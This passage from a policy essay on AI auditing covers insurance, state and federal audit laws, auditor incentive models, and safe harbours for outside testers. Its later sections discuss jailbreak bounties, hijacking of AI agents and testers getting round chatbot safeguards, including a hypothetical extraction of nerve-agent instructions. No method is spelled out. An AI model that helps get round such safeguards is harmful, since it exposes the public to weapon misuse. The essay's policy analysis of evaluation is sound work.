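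Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a model has to pay the claims, which gives it a reason to examine the model properly. If a model has a 5% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage, the expected cost of covering it fully is $2.5 million a year. An insurer that overlooks the danger and charges $500,000 would lose an average of $2 million a year. An IVO that made the same mistake for the same fee might lose its client and its licence, but it wouldn't normally pay for the damage.

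The insurer's incentive is weaker for very large disasters. If the damage could reach $5 billion and the policy pays up to $50 million, the insurer still expects to lose only $2.5 million a year, while the expected damage is $250 million. Disasters are also rare, so an insurer could underprice them for years and win customers before anyone found out. And if no insurer offers cover, a rule requiring it would in effect ban the activity it applies to.

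Defenders of IVOs reply that a licence makes the difference. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate, and the government can discipline the tester. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal on grounds similar to Weil's, because developers would hire their own auditors, who would need no government licence and face no rules on financial independence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive have also argued that competition among certifiers could produce a "race to the top".

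Competition raises standards only if a strict certificate is worth more than a lenient one. Under a full shield, both would block the same lawsuits, so developers would have good reason to buy the easier one. When the certificate is only evidence, opposing lawyers can attack a lenient IVO's methods in front of the jury. Connecticut's weak reward therefore reduces the problem Weil describes, but it also makes companies less likely to volunteer. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than a mandatory scheme for catastrophic risks.

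### Insurance, government purchasing and investors

Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* reports that Fathom also expects certification to bring other rewards, including eligibility for insurance. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where insurers struggled in the 2010s to judge the risk of attacks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their worries with making it standard in industry to take precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

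Checking whether a company uses multi-factor authentication is much easier than checking whether a chatbot gives safe advice. Insurers also lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a public database of incidents, because insurers need those figures to set any price. It also recommends licensing IVOs and creating a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. The backstop would make it easier to require insurance, but it would also give insurers less reason to worry about the worst cases.

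Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. An employee of one such insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks in an article published by LawAI whether outside checks will "devolve into box-ticking exercises". An insurer that pays claims should want to avoid that, unless it can raise premiums faster than its losses grow.

The best evidence on government purchasing comes from the certification of US medical record software. It is voluntary, but vendors can hardly refuse it because hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. A government that bought only certified chatbots could put similar pressure on vendors without limiting anyone's right to sue. But it would still have to choose the right requirements, and the medical record certification will soon stop requiring model cards.

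There seems to be no good evidence yet that investors demand certificates for AI models. They could plausibly start to, since many companies on the New York Stock Exchange published audited accounts before US law required them in the 1930s. Investors in an AI company would want to know about a fault that could lead to expensive lawsuits. But they could ask for a private report, which would leave the public no better informed.

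### A federal review with unpublished rules

The federal government also has a voluntary scheme, but its rules are secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a pre-release review of powerful AI models, and in August the White House presented the result to a group of large AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the rules from press reports and people familiar with the talks.

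Developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and a mix of government officials will review it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. It appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

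Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. The review would then work like a certificate, even though customers couldn't find out what the government had tested. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued for its release, as Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

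The reasons for hiding test questions from developers hardly apply to the list of models the framework covers, or to what happens when a model does badly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the companies' separate pledge on outside evaluation. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but it's a fair question about any pledge that lets a company choose its own auditor.

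### Audits that companies cannot refuse

Illinois has chosen to mandate audits through SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the auditor's report must include any material breach of the law, the state of the company's internal controls, the methods used and any conflicts of interest.

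The audit mainly checks whether a developer has published a proper safety framework and followed it, so a company with an undemanding framework might pass. Fathom wants IVOs to test the models themselves, and compares this testing to a crash test.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The bill grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft that called for audits twice a year. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing it to aviation, where Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem can fly.

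| | Is it voluntary? | Who checks | What they can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Yes | Up to five approved IVOs | Depends on each IVO's methods | Unclear |
| California's SB 813 | Yes | IVOs designated by the state | Not specified | The criteria for IVOs, but not necessarily any audit results |
| White House framework | Yes | Federal officials | A nearly finished model, for up to 30 days | Nothing by September 2026 |
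| Illinois SB 315 | No | An auditor hired by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary of the findings |
| June draft of the federal bill | No | A licensed IVO hired by the developer | Unredacted documents, records and staff | Summaries covering many audits |

The mandatory schemes give auditors a much firmer right to information than the voluntary ones, which a developer can leave if it dislikes an auditor's questions. But Weil's objection applies to both mandatory schemes, because the developer still hires the auditor.

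Anthropic has moved towards supporting mandatory testing. In 2024 it wanted industry, government and universities to develop outside testing by trial and error. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic also suggested exploring a licence for evaluators.

A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, was more cautious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some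 state laws, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Does an expected mandate discourage volunteers?

A company that expects a mandate has some reasons to wait. It might pay for a certificate in 2027 and find that the compulsory audit uses a different standard. A federal law could override Connecticut's scheme altogether. The certificate also loses its value as advertising once every competitor has to pass a similar test.

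Companies that volunteer early can also influence the standards while officials are still writing them, and can find faults before a regulator does. They may hope that volunteering will persuade legislators to drop or soften a mandate. That hope could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, although both had already backed the mandate in Illinois.

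The cost of a second audit may matter more than any of this. If the developer in the earlier example would pay $500,000 for certification and save $300,000 a year in court, it wouldn't volunteer. But if it already needs an audit in Illinois that covers 60% of the work, the certificate costs only another $200,000 and is worth having. California's law encourages reusing audits by directing the state to accept those done for similar rules where practicable. The overlap between Illinois and Connecticut could be smaller, because Illinois auditors check a company's compliance, while Connecticut's IVOs will check models for particular harms.

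Mandates will therefore probably encourage the largest developers to volunteer, if one audit can serve several purposes. They give little incentive to the maker of a symptom-checking app with $5 million in revenue, which falls outside the Illinois law and would have to pay the full price of a certificate. For companies of that size, a certification requirement from an insurer or hospital would be a much stronger incentive than the chance to use a certificate as evidence in a lawsuit that may never happen.

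Voluntary schemes could also make a later mandate more practical. As of July 2026, California had either not enacted the bills that would have required independent AI audits or removed that requirement before passing them. Industry groups opposing a related bill argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without proper standards or enough resources. If these schemes produce a few competent IVOs, that argument will be harder to make.

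## Paying auditors and protecting outside testers

A company might also publish an audit without any promise of protection in court. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers with good news will reveal it, and that buyers will then think worse of every seller who stays silent. By this reasoning, almost every AI company would publish its audits. Few do, partly because some of the argument's assumptions don't hold for them.

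### Why silence should look bad

Suppose three companies sell chatbots that are worth $9, $6 and $3 a month to a customer, depending on how reliable they are. Each company knows its own chatbot's value and can prove it with a free audit. Customers know the three values but can't tell which chatbot has which value.

If nobody publishes, customers will pay the average, $6, for any of the chatbots. The best company can get $9 by publishing, so it does. Customers then know that a silent company's chatbot is worth either $6 or $3, and they offer $4.50. Now the middle company gains $1.50 by publishing. Only the worst company is left, and customers will pay it $3 whether it publishes or not.

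The cost of an audit can stop this chain. If an audit costs $2 a month per customer, the best company still publishes, because the $7 it keeps after paying for the audit is more than the $6 it would get by staying silent. The middle company would keep only $4, so it stays silent and gets $4.50.

Inattentive customers further discourage companies from publishing. Suppose the audit costs only $1, but half of the customers never notice which companies have published and keep offering $6 to silent ones. The middle company then earns an average of $5.25 by staying silent and $5 by publishing, so it stays silent, though it would have published if every customer had paid attention.

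Fear of lawsuits has a similar effect, even if the audit is free. If the middle company's report lists faults that add $2 to its expected legal costs, the company doesn't publish it. New York's employers also had this reason not to post their bias audits, and few did.

A company may also be silent because it has no audit to publish, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. If each company has only a 50% chance of having an audit, customers will offer a silent company $5.25, because it might be a good company that has none. The worst company can then hide a bad result and collect $2.25 more than its chatbot is worth. A rule that made companies reveal whether they had commissioned an audit, even without the result, would let customers tell these companies apart without exposing any trade secrets.

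Public rankings can counter inattention by making it easier to notice which companies have little to show. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But such grades only put pressure on a company if its customers care about them.

### Paying auditors to be careful

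A government could remove the cost by paying auditors itself. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses game theory to show that a way of paying them that seems sensible can result in nobody auditing carefully.

Their model has 50 AI companies, 50 auditors and a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but earns 1 unit less than a cheap auditor, who catches none.

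The companies are racing each other to market. Cutting corners makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If an auditor catches a company cutting corners, that company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before choosing how to behave, so a company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is careful.

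The government might pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a scheme Bova and colleagues call "adversarial incentives". Their alternative, "vigilant incentives", pays every auditor but takes the money back from any who miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the auditors' profits are as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: cheap auditor | Paid unless it misses: careful auditor | Paid unless it misses: cheap auditor |
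|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that under bounties, careful auditors lose money once they have deterred companies from unsafe behaviour, because there are no violations left to find. The auditors then stop investing in careful audits, the companies notice, and the unsafe behaviour returns. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 2 units, a careful auditor would make a profit of 0.2 units when every company was unsafe, but would still lose 1 unit when every company was safe.

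Vigilant incentives pay for the deterrent whether or not there is anyone to catch. A careful auditor facing the companies in the bottom row earns 0.2, while a cheap one misses their unsafe behaviour and has to return the money. To make careful work worthwhile, the payment must be greater than

(extra cost of careful work) ÷ (1 − q²)

where q is the chance that a cheap auditor catches an unsafe company. If q is zero, the payment has to exceed 1 unit. If cheap auditors catch half of the unsafe companies, it has to exceed 1.33 units, and the careful audits also add less.

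Bova and colleagues then calculate what happens over time if auditors and companies tend to copy their more successful peers. They focus on cases where cutting corners benefits a company but harms society overall. With bounties, auditors end up not investing and companies stay unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many auditors become careful and unsafe behaviour falls but doesn't disappear. The top row of the table suggests one reason: when every company is safe, a cheap auditor earns more than a careful one, so standards can slip again. Mixing the two methods works badly, because the system collapses when even 20% of the money is paid as bounties.

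They also have practical objections to bounties. An auditor who earns money only by finding faults may exaggerate them, and hostility could make it harder for auditors to work with the safety staff inside AI companies. A reputation system that rated auditors by the number of faults they found would create the same problem.

Audits are compulsory in the model, so this advice is more relevant to a scheme like Illinois's than to persuading companies to volunteer. The model also leaves out collusion between companies and auditors. The benefits weaken when the number of AI companies falls from 50 to ten, which is closer to the number at the frontier.

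The hardest part would be proving that an auditor missed something. If an auditor had approved Epic's sepsis alarm in 2018, the government would have had no reason to ask for its money back until the Michigan study came out in 2021. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that monitors AI companies well enough to find what auditors missed.

### A prize for the safer model

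In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose rewarding the companies instead of the auditors. A regulator would test every model before release and reject those below a minimum safety score. It would pair the rest at random and give the company with the safer model in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. This is an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent on safety.

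Suppose it costs $1 million to reach the minimum and the bonus is worth $400,000. With only a minimum, a company has no reason to spend more than $1 million. In the auction, a company that expects its rival to stop there can spend $1,010,000 and win the bonus. The rival can work this out too, so both have a reason to spend more. In Bornstein and colleagues' experiments, the auction raised safety by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a minimum alone.

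The regulator needs a single score that ranks models by safety and rises with spending, but nobody has such a score for chatbots. One chatbot might give better medical advice while another is harder to trick into helping a criminal. If the score measured only one of these qualities, companies would have a reason to neglect the other.

### Audits that nobody commissioned

Outsiders can also test a product without the company's permission or money. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women.

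In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three programs and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Errors on lighter-skinned men, first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
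| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first study released new versions within seven months. Publicity probably caused much of the improvement, since Amazon and Kairos, which hadn't faced it, did worse than all three. This wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and those two companies may have differed from the others in other ways. The three companies also knew how the researchers had tested them and could have concentrated on similar photographs.

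Black-box access was enough to show which customers the products served badly, and the companies could find the causes themselves.

### Two promises to testers

A researcher who tests a chatbot can lose her account, because she usually has to accept terms that forbid what she wants to try, such as getting around the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised pictures. Losing several paid accounts without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars.

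They report that some testers respond by choosing less sensitive topics or sharing their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the company doesn't sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, the company would give up claims against these researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking the technical locks on copyrighted work.

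The second promise is a technical safe harbour, under which the company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, restores any it suspended wrongly, and offers a transparent appeal. In return, testers report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company should not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith.

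These promises can't protect testers from prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is a crime even as a test, and only governments can promise not to prosecute. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a HackerOne lawyer says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

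Researchers also asked for an exemption from section 1201, which US officials refused in 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms, not to that law. If she was right, most testers benefit more from the promise about accounts than from the promise not to sue.

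*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, extends the proposal to cover what happens after someone finds a flaw. They want testers to use a standard report form and companies to accept reports about many kinds of flaw, including those that traditional security programmes exclude. They also propose a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, because a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others.

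### What companies offered by late 2026

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre still complained that companies implicitly threatened to ban people who exposed safety flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

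HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard terms in January 2026 that resemble the legal safe harbour (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them agrees not to sue good-faith AI researchers, exempts them from some of its terms of service and supports them if someone else sues. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but its entry on the platform in May did not show that it had adopted the AI terms.

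Anthropic has a safe harbour for people who look for security holes in its computer systems. It promises not to take legal action against those who have acted in good faith "in our sole determination", a condition Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier. The policy contains no promise about accounts, and its bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks or harmful answers, though testers can report these by email.

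OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March. It covers attacks that hijack an AI agent at least half of the time, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways around account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may pay for other fixable flaws that lead directly to harm.

Both companies handle the most dangerous jailbreaks in separate programmes. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a method that reliably extracts detailed information about biological threats, and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a similar discovery in April. Testers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it.

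These programmes reward people for finding flaws, but they give the public little information. A company can receive dozens of serious reports and publish none. Longpre and colleagues propose letting the tester publish after a fixed delay, as Buolamwini and Gebru could.

### Misuse under cover of research

Longpre and colleagues say protection would depend on a person's conduct, so a criminal could not get it just by claiming to be a researcher. Someone who broke the law, hid the flaw or used it to hurt people would fail a later check and have no defence against a lawsuit.

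This reply works well for the promise not to sue, because a court can judge a tester's conduct afterwards, but it is weaker for the promise about accounts. If a company relaxes its filters for a tester who says he is studying nerve agents, he may get the instructions long before anyone reviews his behaviour, and he could keep them even if he reports the flaw properly.

Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance. The company could trace the access it gave each institution, and the institution would be responsible for any misuse. A company that dislikes this could keep suspending accounts as it does now but let an independent body hear appeals. That would be safer, but a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting.

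Secrecy is easier to justify for biological tests, since a published jailbreak might help someone make a weapon. That reason is much weaker once the company has fixed the flaw, unless the same method still works on a competitor's model. A fixed delay before publication, with exceptions that someone outside the company approves, would suit the risk better than a permanent ban.

### Audits bought for show

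A company could also buy a lenient audit, or open a narrow bounty, and advertise the result. In the earlier example, if all three companies could buy the same certificate, customers would learn nothing from it and go back to offering $6 for each chatbot. The best company would have no reason to pay for a strict audit unless customers could distinguish it from a lenient one.

Bounty results are particularly easy to misread. A bounty that excludes jailbreaks provides no evidence about them, and a lack of reports may only mean that few skilled people took part. Bova and colleagues don't consider bounties good substitutes for audits, because bounties can miss problems in a system's basic design and aren't meant to show that a company complies with a rule.

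They do think bounties work well for their usual purpose. The company offers the reward itself and normally faces no penalty for what people find, so it has a reason to want good reports. If a regulator started fining companies based on those reports, companies might offer smaller rewards or exclude more flaws from their bounties.

Protecting outside testers partly addresses the problem of audits done for show. If a company advertises a clean audit, anyone with an account can look for faults that the auditor should have caught. This works well for a face recognition program that fails on one group of customers. It doesn't help when the audit's conclusions depend on training records or internal models that customers can't reach. In those cases, someone with more access has to check the auditors.

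### When should public bodies do the auditing?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for an answer in nine existing auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They propose three steps for deciding who should audit advanced AI:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the risks are large or poorly understood, if checking is difficult, or if the auditor has to see sensitive information.
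2. Ask who can do the work efficiently, given how many audits there will be and how rare the necessary skills are.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard black-box tests. Stein and colleagues, like Weil, expect auditors to be lenient when the company selects them, and would therefore use such auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

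The number of products also matters. The US government can take a large part in certifying airliners because few companies make them, but there are too many radio devices for officials to test each one. Similarly, officials could test the few most capable AI models themselves and supervise private auditors who test the many hiring tools. New York's experience suggests that this supervision has to be active.

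The study describes how governments divide up this work but doesn't measure whether the results are good. Heavy public involvement in nuclear security may be wise, or it may only reflect the industry's history. Some of the measurements are also crude. For example, Stein and colleagues estimated public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results.

Their conclusion doesn't conflict much with Bova and colleagues' preference for private auditors. In that model, a government regulator deters more unsafe behaviour than private auditors do, but it also slows companies down when the risks are low. A government that used vigilant incentives would still need its own experts to find what the auditors had missed.

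Those experts would be hard to find. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this work, many of them technical specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred outside assessors worldwide, so one such jurisdiction could need most of them.
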